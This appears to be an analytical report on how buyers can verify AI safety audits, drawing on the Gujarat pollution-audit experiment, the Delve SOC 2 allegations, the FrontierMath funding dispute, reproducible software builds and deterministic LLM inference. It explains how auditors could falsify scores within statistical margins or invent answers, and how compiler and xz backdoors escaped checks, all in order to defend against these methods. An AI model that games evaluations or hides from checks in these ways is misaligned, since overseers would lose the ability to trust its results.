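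At plants that still paid their own auditors, auditors also reported more accurately if one of their clients' plants had recently been re-measured. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that re-checking has some effect without a change in payment. But they expect re-checking alone to be a weak incentive, because an auditor who wants to be rehired can still profit from a reputation for leniency. They also think random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

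The 80% figure may not carry over to AI audits. The colleges went back to the plant and measured again, rather than only re-scoring the auditors' files. The AI equivalent is an independent body re-running a test on the chatbot without notice. The colleges could also count on the regulator to act. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. The chance of detection also grew with each visit an auditor falsified. If visits were selected for re-checking independently, an auditor who falsified the readings from five visits had a 67% chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them.

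The regulations also fixed the pollutants and the legal limits, so auditors had little room to choose an easy test. The hospital's auditor, however, writes the prompts and decides what counts as a refusal. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about falsified results but much weaker evidence about choosing easy tests, which may tempt an AI auditor more.

### The Delve allegations

Many companies that buy software, including AI products, ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on the seller's security controls. A "Type II" report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for these audits. In March 2026, an anonymous writer whose employer had been a Delve customer accused the company of producing fake audit reports (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

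DeepDelver analysed a leaked collection of 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports said that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and all left out the same word. All 259 also said that the company had made no significant staff changes. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had supplied a description of its business. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote these conclusions, that audit firms signed them without independent checks, and that Delve's software offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.

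Delve denies this. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. In an email to customers, which DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive said that the claims were false and that the exposed document linked to draft reports.

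Shared templates could innocently explain the identical sentence about security software. They explain the claims of no significant staff changes less well, since 259 companies are unlikely to have all gone months without one. The auditors might have corrected such statements before signing, so the final reports matter more than the drafts.

The official response has so far concerned the wider market. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the Peer Review Board of the AICPA, the American accountants' body, has been monitoring firms that carry out many SOC 2 audits with outside software, but this is not a finding about Delve. WeMoral, which sells software for whistleblowers and so has an interest in the story, reports in *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* that a class action naming Delve began in a federal court in California on 21 April 2026. The filing does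 not prove the allegations. Corporate Compliance Insights describes them as unproven, and none of these accounts reports a ruling by a court or regulator.

Other consequences came faster. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, quietly dropped the company. Delve offered all its customers free repeat audits and security tests from April, according to Infinity Compliance.

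If the allegations are true, re-checking one customer's file would probably have found nothing wrong. A SOC 2 report has no score to recompute, and a hash can match invented meeting minutes as well as real ones. A buyer with a single report could not have known that 258 others were missing the same word. DeepDelver found the pattern by comparing reports, which took only a text search once somebody had the whole collection. Companies normally keep these reports confidential, so outsiders could not compare them until the leak.

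An oversight body could compare an auditor's work across clients without relying on a leak, because it can demand many files from the same auditor. WeMoral reports that the AICPA's reviewers are now instructed to flag identical testing across different clients. The same comparison would suit AI audits. An auditor who reported almost the same failures for ten unrelated chatbots would need to explain the similarity, even if each of the ten bundles replayed correctly.

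A buyer can also ask to see the work behind a report. DeepDelver says quite a few large customers never opened its employer's SOC 2 report, but some asked for evidence such as the penetration test, a staged attack on the company's systems. The company had never had one, and it lost several deals while those customers' reviews dragged on. Asking for evidence protected those customers, but they had no reason to tell other buyers, and the company didn't tell them either.

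The price was another warning. DeepDelver says that Delve's offer fell from $15,000 to $6,000 and included a 200-hour penetration test. That is at most $30 an hour for specialist work. As in Gujarat, the fee looked too low to pay for a real audit, and a buyer could have noticed this without replaying anything. This is a good argument for making auditors disclose their fees.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

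The dispute over FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics for AI models, was about funding, not false data. Epoch AI built the test from hundreds of original problems and announced it in November 2024, when leading models could solve fewer than 2% of them. The next month, OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the test only after that report.

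OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with them, and said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and nobody has produced evidence that it trained on them. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the 25% score was genuine, although Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

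Re-scoring o3's stored answers would have given about 25% whether or not OpenAI had trained on the problems, and would have revealed nothing about the contract. An evidence bundle can include a signed statement of who paid for a test and who saw it in advance, but a buyer cannot verify by calculation that the statement is complete.

Epoch ran its own test in April 2025, after OpenAI released o3 to the public, and got about 10%, lower than OpenAI's original score. The re-run couldn't settle whether the original score was fair, because Epoch used a newer set of problems, OpenAI may have given its model more computing power, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The result was still useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for o3.

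Holding back part of the test addresses the conflict more directly. Epoch arranged to keep some of the solutions from OpenAI. If a model did much better on problems whose solutions its developer had seen than on equally hard problems whose solutions the developer had not seen, readers would have reason to suspect that the model had been trained on the test. This works only if someone plans it in advance and keeps the solutions secret from the funder.

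### Can good evidence make up for a dependent auditor?

Ghanem and Al-Bander think re-checking cannot remove the auditor's conflict of interest. They grade each audit from 0 to 3 on the auditor's independence, the evidence, and how little technology the auditor's AI tools share with the system under audit. The lowest of the three becomes the grade for the whole audit. If a regulator appoints and pays the auditor, the audit earns a 3 for independence, but it still gets 0 overall if the auditor runs the developer's own model over the developer's unverified account of events.

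The third grade matters for re-checking, because checkers who use the same tools tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a standard formula for how many independent opinions n checkers are worth when their errors have a correlation of ρ:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between checkers (ρ) is 0.5, no number of them is worth more than two independent checkers. In one study, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent judges. Ten hospitals that all re-scored the chatbot's answers with the same marking model would have far fewer than ten independent checks. If that model counts an answer as a refusal because it opens with an apology, all ten hospitals will accept the same bad answers.

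The hospital's auditor scores 2 for independence because the developer pays it. If the auditor relies on the developer's ordinary logs, its evidence scores 1, so the audit cannot score above 1. An independently witnessed log would raise the evidence score to 2, and the audit's score too if the tools also scored at least 2. Running the test in an enclave would raise the evidence score to 3, but the audit would stay at 2 because of the auditor's independence score. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally require a 3 for independence in safety-critical uses, so an auditor paid by the developer could not meet that standard, whatever evidence it published.

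The argument for taking the lowest grade is that a single weakness can be enough to obtain an undeserved pass, however strong the audit is elsewhere. A captured auditor will sign any opinion, altered evidence will support any conclusion, and tools that share the developer's model will miss what that model misses.

Good evidence can replace an auditor's independence for a result that buyers can compute themselves, but not for the auditor's overall opinion. If a hospital has the prompts, the answers and a fixed scoring rule, it can calculate the score itself and see that an auditor who reported 98% should have reported 93%. This works only if the answers are genuine and somebody does the calculation. The auditor still needs to be independent when choosing the prompts and wording the conclusion.

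The evidence grade also reflects who could have altered a record, not whether buyers can read it. An enclave that releases only a percentage can get a 3, while 1,000 published answers in a witnessed log get a 2. The published answers would be more useful to a pharmacist looking for refusals that were marked incorrectly.

Taking the lowest grade also assumes that a 2 for independence is about as strong as a 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that their scales must meet this requirement and that they have not proved the scales do. If someone split one level of the independence scale into two, some audits would get a different overall grade even though nothing about them had changed.

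They also calculate how often different audits would catch a fault that the audited system had missed. The calculation assumes that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, a firm paid by the audited company 90%, and an auditor appointed by a regulator 100%. With top-grade evidence and tools, these auditors would catch and report an average of 56%, 84% and 93% of faults across four types. The differences come entirely from the assumed reporting rates, so they illustrate but do not test the claim that evidence cannot replace independence.

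The same calculation shows that audits with the same grade can catch very different shares of faults. A company that reviews itself gets 0, the lowest grade. So does an audit by an outside firm with witnessed logs, if the firm's AI tools use the same model as the audited system. On average, the self-review catches none of the missed faults and the outside audit catches 29%. The gap would be smaller if an adversary could choose the type of fault, because the outside audit catches only 9% of faults of the types it is worst at. A grade of 0 is therefore a reasonable warning about determined cheating, but a poor guide to how well an audit catches faults caused by ordinary carelessness.

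The Gujarat experiment only partly supports the lowest-grade rule. Duflo and colleagues also believe that re-checking and payment reform each depend on the other. But their tentative finding about auditors whom the plants still paid suggests that better checking can help even without payment reform. A lowest-grade rule would not show that improvement.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol publishes the three separate grades as well as the lowest one, and the separate grades are more useful to a buyer. The hospital could use the evidence grade to decide how far to trust the 98% figure, and the independence grade to decide how far to trust the auditor's choice of prompts and its conclusion that the chatbot is safe.

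## What reproducible software builds show about who re-runs checks

The estimate of when a dishonest report pays assumed a 25% chance that any buyer would check the hospital's evidence bundle. Nobody knows the real figure for AI audits, because buyers have hardly begun to replay them. Users of free software have been able to repeat one kind of check for more than ten years, and their habits are a better guide than an assumed figure.

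Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which a computer can run but people can barely read. Most users download the machine code. They can inspect the source code of an open-source program, but they can't tell whether the file they downloaded came from it. An attacker who broke into the machine that compiles the program could add a backdoor (a hidden way in) to the machine code without changing the published source.

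In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about the Debian operating system, Levsen (2026) calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the program bit for bit. Independent parties can then compile the program and compare their file's hash with that of the published file. This check is stricter than repeating a test of a chatbot, because an honest rebuild should produce exactly the same file.

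### Compilers that hide their own tampering

Compiling the source code yourself does not help if the compiler is corrupt. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this danger in 1974, in a security evaluation for the US Air Force, and Ken Thompson made it famous in a lecture ten years later. Thompson's compiler added a backdoor when it compiled a security-sensitive program, such as the one that handles logins. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it added the malicious code that made the compiler do both of these things. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the source, and every later version of the compiler would still carry them.

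If two honest people rebuild a program with such a compiler, they will get matching files that are both corrupt. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that other tools can do the same damage. They corrupted one ordinary utility among the ready-made tools used to build everything else in NixOS, a Linux operating system. The corruption spread to almost every program in the system's installer, although all the source code was clean. Anyone who rebuilt those programs from the same starting tools would have got a perfect match.

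Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a defence that Henry Spencer had sketched in 1998. To test a suspect compiler A, which was supposedly made by compiling its own source code with itself, the checker needs an unrelated compiler T:

1. Use T to compile A's source code. The resulting compiler, B, contains different machine code from A, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave just as A's source code prescribes.
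2. Use B to compile A's source code again, which gives a third compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A has no hidden instructions, A and B follow the same source code and give the same output, so C matches A. If A secretly passes extra instructions to its own copies, C lacks them and does not match A. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC. T can have faults, as long as they don't affect this test. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source.

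Similarly, if one hospital re-scored a chatbot's answers with an unrelated marking model, other hospitals could learn more from its result than from nine hospitals that all used the same marking model.

### Removing the harmless differences

Two builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with either. A compiler may write the date or the name of the folder it ran in into the finished file, and it may process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Developers have removed these differences one at a time by making their tools take a fixed date from a setting, sort lists of files before using them, and leave out folder names. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, maintains a program that deliberately disturbs the file system to expose hidden dependence on it, and another that pinpoints where two files differ.

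Bitcoin's developers were early users of the method, because a tampered wallet program could steal its users' money. From about 2011, several of them built each release separately and published signed hashes of the results. The Tor Project followed in 2013 with its anonymous web browser, an obvious target for governments. Debian's volunteers began applying the method the same year to a complete operating system with tens of thousands of packages. By May 2026, according to Levsen, they had fixed 4,347 bugs that made packages unreproducible.

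The table gives recent results. The Debian figure comes from Levsen, and the Nix figure from *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025). Nix supplies the packages for NixOS. The Reproducible Builds project's July 2026 report summarises the studies of Android apps and Python packages, and its February report (Reproducible Builds, 2026) summarises the one on Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

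| Software | Date | What people tried to rebuild | Share that matched exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, on ordinary PC processors | May 2026 | The packages Debian distributes | 97.2%, with 512 source packages failing |
| Nix | April 2023 | More than 70,000 packages | About 90.5% |
| Android apps from the F-Droid store | Published 2018 to 2026 | 18,904 versions that had matched when published | About 78% |
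| Python packages | 2026 | Popular releases, from a set of 12,180 | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool |
| Docker images | 2026 | Images from 2,000 public projects | 2.7% of the 56% that built at all |

Debian also runs test builds, in which the same team builds a package twice under different conditions. Reproducible Builds lists 36,285 of the next release's 37,679 source packages (96.3%) as reproducible in these tests. A test build shows that a package can be reproduced, but only a rebuild of the distributed file can reveal tampering with what users download.

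How well publishers prepare seems to explain much of the variation in the table. Nix records the exact environment for every build, and 98% of the Python packages in its April 2023 collection matched. The Python packages in the table come from the main public index, where publishers build in whatever environment they like. The comparison is rough because the two sets of packages differ. Even Nix is fragile. In June 2020, an update to one installation tool reduced the match rate for its Python packages to 6%. An AI auditor who assembles a bundle after the test, from whatever files survive, should expect results closer to Docker's than to Debian's.

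### Who rebuilds, and who uses the results

A rebuilder is a service that continually recompiles a system's published packages and reports which ones match. Levsen counted five or six for Debian in May 2026, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He appealed for more and asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him. Rebuilding takes substantial computing power. In August 2025 he set up six new rebuilding workers with 16 processor cores each, according to Reproducible Builds (2025). The Nix study used 14,296 hours of build time for 709,816 packages. That is only about 73 seconds per package, but the total is far more than an ordinary user would spend checking the whole collection.

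*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes an attempt to share the work among people who already compile Nix packages. The system collects signed hashes from them and compares the results. It had gathered more than 150,000 reports from a small group of users. Malka and Engelen write that covering the whole package collection depends on whether trusted outsiders will contribute computing power.

Few users appear to consult the results. They can check their own packages with a small program, *debian-repro-status* (Lib.rs, 2024). In Levsen's example, it found that 60 of the 2,268 packages on a computer were not reproducible. Acting on such results automatically is harder. Malka and colleagues concluded in their 2025 Nix study that, with few exceptions, the infrastructure users would need did not exist. Later that year, in November, the developer of the main rebuilding software released an experimental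 tool that installs a package only if a chosen number of trusted rebuilders have confirmed it (kpcyrd, *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*).

Debian's release team uses the rebuilders more than Debian's users do. In May 2026, the team began, with some exceptions, to keep packages out of the next release if they were new and a rebuilder could not reproduce them, or if they were existing packages that had stopped being reproducible (Reproducible Builds, 2026). This rule benefits even users who have never heard of reproducible builds. A hospital group or an insurer could do the same for AI products by refusing any audit that its own checker could not replay.

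According to the documentation of rebuilderd, the software behind most rebuilding services, a failed rebuild is more likely to come from an irregular build process than from an attack. But some mismatches point to real faults. In August 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that a loss of reproducibility had exposed a problem with the security policies of AppArmor, a tool that restricts what Linux programs may do.

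A discrepancy over grep, a common search program, is closer to the hospital's situation. Arch Linux's rebuilder had marked grep as reproducible, but *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch* (cen, 2026) reported a rebuild that did not match. The build fetched translations from a remote site, and these had since changed. kpcyrd replied that the early confirmations still protected users, but that nobody could now repeat the check for a later auditor. Anyone re-checking an AI audit should therefore do so soon after publication and keep a signed record of the result.

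None of these discrepancies was an attack. The essay *Reproducible Builds* (2024) argues that reproducible builds have no impact on supply chain security and take a lot of time, energy and resources. The shortage of caught attackers is weak evidence for that view, because attackers who expect a rebuild may choose another method. But it isn't evidence that reproducible builds improve security, and one of the most serious recent attacks did use another method.

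### What a matching build would have said about xz

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was investigating why remote logins on some Debian machines took half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and discovered a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on affected machines. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent about three years winning the project maintainer's trust to put it there.

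Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, explains that the attacker hid malicious machine code in the public source repository, disguised as compressed test files. The code did nothing without activating instructions, which appeared only in the release archive, a packaged copy of the source that Jia Tan had prepared and signed. Many Linux systems built xz from that archive. Rebuilders who started from the same archive would have produced the same backdoored file, and their hashes would have matched. Malka found xz reproducible in all 17 Nix snapshots he sampled from 2017 to 2023.

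A matching build would have ruled out tampering during compilation, but it could not have shown that the source was harmless or was the same code others had been reading in the public repository.

Malka proposes building such programs twice, once from the release archive and once from a snapshot of the repository, and comparing the results. When he tried this on the backdoored version, the files were identical because the backdoor activates only on certain systems, and NixOS was not one of them. After he changed a setting so that it would activate, the infected file was 258 kilobytes and the clean one was 210. The method therefore detects a difference between two sources only if the difference changes the finished program.

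Comparing the archives themselves has limited use because maintainers often add files to a release for good reasons. Since December 2025, a service called orig-check has tried to regenerate the archives Debian uses and look for differences, according to Reproducible Builds (2025). A determined attacker could still adapt. In Debian's *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a mailing-list discussion from days after the discovery, one developer expected that Jia Tan would have put the missing instructions in the public repository if Debian had built from there. Another replied that more people build and test from the repository, so in theory somebody might have noticed.

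Mistakes in the auditor's scoring code can mislead a hospital, much as the release archive put a backdoor into Linux systems, because every re-checker who runs the code will repeat them. A re-checker could instead write a new scoring program from the published definition of a refusal, and a difference between the two totals would show where to look. Public code helped Freund trace a symptom to the backdoor, although he was not re-checking anything at the time. A count of successful replays would not include this benefit of publishing evidence.

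### When every buyer can leave the checking to another

Once one buyer has checked a bundle and published the result, every other buyer benefits without repeating the check. Each therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose n buyers rely on the same audit. A check costs whoever does it c, and each buyer gains v if at least one of them checks, where v is larger than c. They all decide at the same time, and each stays idle with probability q. A buyer who checks ends up with v − c for certain. A buyer who stays idle gets v unless all the other n − 1 stay idle too, so the expected gain is v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). If one option were better, everyone would choose it, so in a balanced outcome the two must be equal:

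v − c = v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1))

Nobody checks if all n buyers stay idle, and the probability of this is qⁿ, or

(c/v)^(n/(n−1))

If a check costs a tenth of what it is worth to each buyer, the chance that nobody checks rises from 1% with two buyers to about 8% with ten, and to close to 10% with a very large number. It rises because each buyer relies more on the others as their number grows. Each one checks 90% of the time when there are two buyers and about 23% of the time when there are ten.

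A failure rate of 8% is tolerable, but it depends on checks being cheap. If a check costs half of what it is worth to each buyer, the chance that nobody checks rises to 25% with two buyers and 46% with ten. With ten buyers, the earlier guess of a 25% chance that at least one buyer checks corresponds to a check costing about 77% of what it is worth to each buyer. If a check costs more than it is worth to any single buyer, nobody checks, even when the buyers together would gain far more than it costs.

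The hospital's numbers could easily fall in that last range. A pharmacist needs more than 33 hours to read 1,000 answers. If each of ten hospitals values the reassurance at 20 hours of a pharmacist's time, none will do the reading alone, even though the reassurance is worth 200 hours to the ten together.

The model assumes that all buyers have the same costs and gains, know how many others there are, and cannot talk to each other. It also assumes that one check is enough to find any fault and that the checker tells everyone. Real buyers differ, and a large hospital chain with much to lose may check regardless of what the others do. Buyers who can talk may appoint one of themselves to check, which solves the problem. The assumption that the checker tells everyone is the most doubtful. Some customers who asked for evidence in the Delve affair dropped the deal without warning anyone, so their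 checks protected nobody else. People who rebuild free software publish everything, but conviction and professional interest also motivate them, and the model leaves those out.

### Relying on a few specialist re-checkers

Experience with free software suggests that a few specialists would do most of the re-running of AI audits, and that buyers would rely on them. A hospital would still have to trust strangers, but with much less, because the specialists would only repeat work that is already public, while the auditor also chose the prompts and worded the conclusion.

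Several re-checkers can also check each other's work. If three of them examine the same bundle, the hospital needs only one to be both competent and honest. That one can point to answer 417, which was counted as a refusal even though it names a dose. Even if the other two disagree, anyone can open the file and confirm the error. Without the bundle, a second auditor would need the same private access as the first to contradict the result.

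kpcyrd's tool must decide automatically and cannot weigh an argument, so it counts confirmations. According to Docs.rs' *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, its users choose which rebuilders to rely on and trust that too few of them will collude to reach the threshold. Suppose a hospital system accepts an audit when three of five re-checkers confirm it, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt, enough to pass a false result, is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single re-checker. The calculation fails if all five use the same faulty scoring code or depend on the same developer for income. Reproducible Builds' meeting notes, *User verification*, recommend giving users the full records of several builds, because a single signed statement that a package is reproducible would only move their trust to whoever signed it.

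These specialists need to be paid, and donors support much of the work on free software. *Free software activities in march 2026* (Lamb, 2026) notes that the Reproducible Builds project operates under a non-profit umbrella organisation and asks readers to become supporters. Some companies also contribute because they use the software. Reproducible Builds (2025) reports that Google has started its own rebuilding project and that SUSE has made reproducible builds an official goal for its business version of Linux. Hospital chatbots have no comparable community of volunteers, so AI re-checkers will probably need paying customers.

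The developer is the worst candidate, since a re-checker it chose and paid would have the same conflict of interest as the auditor. Developers could still pay into a central fund that appoints the re-checkers, as the proposed federal clearinghouse would appoint auditors. Insurers have a more direct motive, because they lose money when a bad product gets a good report. For re-scoring, where the costs are small, the simplest arrangement is a joint fund run by buyers. If ten hospitals split the cost of the pharmacist's 33 hours equally, each would pay for 3.3 hours.

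Paying for re-checks can also tempt people to fake them. A rebuilder can copy the published hash and report a match without compiling anything, and a re-checker can write "980 confirmed" without checking any marks. The fund could test for this by secretly planting a few false marks in some of the bundles it sends out and paying only the re-checkers who find them.

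## Can an AI evaluation be repeated with the same result?

An honest re-run of the hospital's test, unlike a rebuild of a program, may give a different result. The hospital has to know how much of the difference is ordinary variation before it can learn anything from the re-run.

### Why one prompt can give two answers

The first cause of variation is deliberate randomness. At each step of an answer, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An auditor can make the draws repeatable by recording the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. The auditor can also set the model's "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token.

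Answers still vary at temperature zero. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described sending a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

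The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Because computers round floating-point numbers after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum, 1,004, rounds to 1,000, and so does the second. The total is 1,000.

1,000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The total is 1,010.

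Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are smaller, but the order of addition can still change the total. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in random orders, it got 102 different totals. A tiny error usually doesn't change a chatbot's answer, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher.

The order of the additions can change between runs of the same prompt because it depends on how busy the server is. A server processes prompts from many users together in a batch. Each operation runs on a kernel, a small program for the graphics chip, which splits long sums between parts of the chip in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. Thinking Machines Lab pointed out that repeating one multiplication on the same data always gives the same result, contrary to many engineers' explanation that the variation came from the chip's parallel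 parts finishing in an unpredictable order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies changing batch sizes as the largest source of variation.

One changed token can alter the rest of an answer, because the model chooses each new token based on the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again alongside other requests. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

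Overall scores vary much less between runs than individual answers do. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. If the hospital's chatbot varied as much, about 25 of its 1,000 answers could switch between refusal and failure while the total barely changed. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence against an auditor.

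### Making the output repeatable

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests share the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels, all 1,000 answers it generated about Feynman were identical. Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes based on this idea. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has also built batch-invariant kernels into its training and serving software, with "minimal performance overhead" according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

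The deterministic modes do not always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of each program's mode by comparing the raw numbers from which a model picks its next token. The tests varied the batch size, how the software divided up a prompt, and whether it reused earlier work. With one small Llama model, three of the four versions matched every time. With a small Gemma model, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch in the raw numbers does not necessarily change the wording of the answer, but a buyer should ask for a repeatability test on the model it is buying rather than rely on the name of a setting.

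Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, comes with a computer-checked proof that scheduling and reused work don't affect the output, though the proof assumes that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly. Its output matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. But Vosti runs on only one graphics chip, so it can't run the largest models. They also point out that repeatable output can be wrong, since a program that always returned zeros would pass their test.

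Detent is designed to reduce the slowdown from deterministic serving. Serving programs normally choose among several kernels according to the batch, but their built-in deterministic modes use one slow, conservative kernel for each operation. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes in advance only the choices that depend on the batch. *CoRun* (2026) instead describes padding batches to a fixed shape so that most ordinary kernels give the same result.

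LLM-42 lets the model generate text at full speed and checks it afterwards. Every few dozen tokens, the system recomputes the latest ones in a block of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the tokens match, it releases them to the user. If they don't, it keeps those before the first mismatch, substitutes the recomputed token at that point and continues from there. In one of the researchers' tests, more than half of the requests needed no correction.

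In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built, also called EigenAI, that fixes the chip model, software versions and seed for every request. The company running the model publishes an encrypted, signed record of each answer. Anyone can challenge the answer during a set period, and a group of verifiers then re-runs the request inside enclaves. If fewer than two-thirds of them get exactly the same output, the company loses a deposit. The scheme therefore depends on most verifiers being honest, because if more than a third were dishonest, they could penalise the company for a correct answer.

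The table shows how much overhead these methods add to ordinary operation. The tests used different models and workloads, so the figures give only a rough ranking.

| Method | Measured cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers | An early version that the lab had barely optimised |
| Built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang, as measured by Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual time per token | Mismatches on some models |
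| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token | Settings tuned for one kind of traffic can be four times slower on another |
| LLM-42 | About 2% fewer tokens per second when one request in eleven must be repeatable | Cannot reuse work from earlier turns of a conversation |
| EigenAI | 1.8% more delay, by its makers' measurement | No matching outputs between two generations of Nvidia chip |

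LLM-42 suits an audit well because a developer could make the auditor's 1,000 prompts repeatable without doing the same for every customer. By contrast, in the test with eleven requests, switching on SGLang's deterministic mode for one request cut the whole batch's speed by more than half. LLM-42 loses this advantage when everyone needs repeatable answers. Xin and colleagues found that LLM-42 took about four to five times as long as Detent to complete a typical request when all requests had to be repeatable, compared with 15% to 20% longer when only 2% did.

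Hardware is the hardest obstacle to repeating an AI evaluation with the same result. Alves and colleagues got identical results in 10,000 runs on Nvidia's H100 chips, but none of their outputs matched between the H100 and the older A100. Even on identical chips, faulty memory corrupted some early results until the researchers turned on error correction. Anyone re-running an audit therefore needs the same type of chip, software and settings as the auditor.

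The hospital cannot impose any of this on a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer has to switch on repeatable output and disclose the set-up. Gond and colleagues suspect that overhead is why people still use deterministic modes mostly for debugging and verification. Detent and EigenAI have made overhead a weaker reason to avoid these modes. If the developer cooperates, a re-run is almost as strict a check as rebuilding free software, and even one changed character needs an explanation.

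### Comparing two scores statistically

Without exact repetition, the hospital can still ask whether two scores differ by more than chance would explain. This is statistical replay. If each run tests n prompts and the refusal rate is p, and the two runs are independent draws, their scores should differ by less than this margin 95% of the time:

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

If an auditor reports a score of 98% from a sample of 1,000, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so any new score from 96.8% to 99.2% would be consistent with the auditor's.

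Suppose the auditor marked ten failures as refusals, which raised the score from a true 97% to 98%. A fresh run would probably score near 97%, well within the margin, and would have only about a one-in-three chance of falling far enough below 98% to raise suspicion. Re-scoring the stored answers with a sound scoring program would give 970 out of 1,000 every time. A pharmacist's spot check of 200 answers would probably expose the problem too.

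The proposal to re-run 2% of submitted evaluations would have the same weakness, because an auditor who knows the margin of error can falsify results within it. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. Averaging many re-runs would reduce it only to about 0.9 points, because the auditor's original result still comes from a single run.

However, treating the runs as independent draws probably overstates the noise, because both use the same prompts. A chatbot may refuse most of them every time and vary its response to only a few. If the marks varied on ten prompts and stayed the same on the other 990, the margin would shrink to about 0.4 points, and a one-point falsification would almost certainly be detectable. The hospital would have to run each prompt several times to find out how consistent the chatbot is.

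If the auditor publishes a mark for every prompt, the hospital can also compare the two runs prompt by prompt. If the auditor marked honestly and the chatbot hasn't changed, about as many prompts should switch from refusal to failure as from failure to refusal. If 13 switched to failure and two to refusal, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Xin and colleagues used to check that Detent did not change a model's accuracy.

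This comparison is most useful against invented answers, which re-scoring does not catch. If an auditor made up ten good answers, the real chatbot would tend to fail on those ten prompts when they were run again. A lopsided result does not prove dishonesty, because the developer may have changed the chatbot between the two runs. Checking for such a change requires methods such as DiFR, which verify a model's output despite ordinary noise.

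### Agents, changing websites and AI graders

Repeatable arithmetic does not guarantee the same result when an agent browses websites or uses other software. If the hospital's chatbot looks up doses online and the website changes, an honest re-run can give a different answer. EigenAI does not yet cover such outside calls, although Alves and colleagues plan to add signed records of them. An auditor can save each website's response and play it back to the agent later, but if the agent makes a new request, there is no saved response to give it.

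Qin and Tong (2026) argue in *What Does an Evaluation License?* that re-running an agent, its environment or an AI grader produces new evidence and cannot reconstruct a past result. In AgentBench, for example, agents carry out tasks on a computer, and the scoring program then inspects the files and settings they leave behind, so an agent's written answer alone does not show whether it succeeded. To re-score a past run, a checker needs a saved copy of the computer's final state, or at least a record of everything the scoring program inspected.

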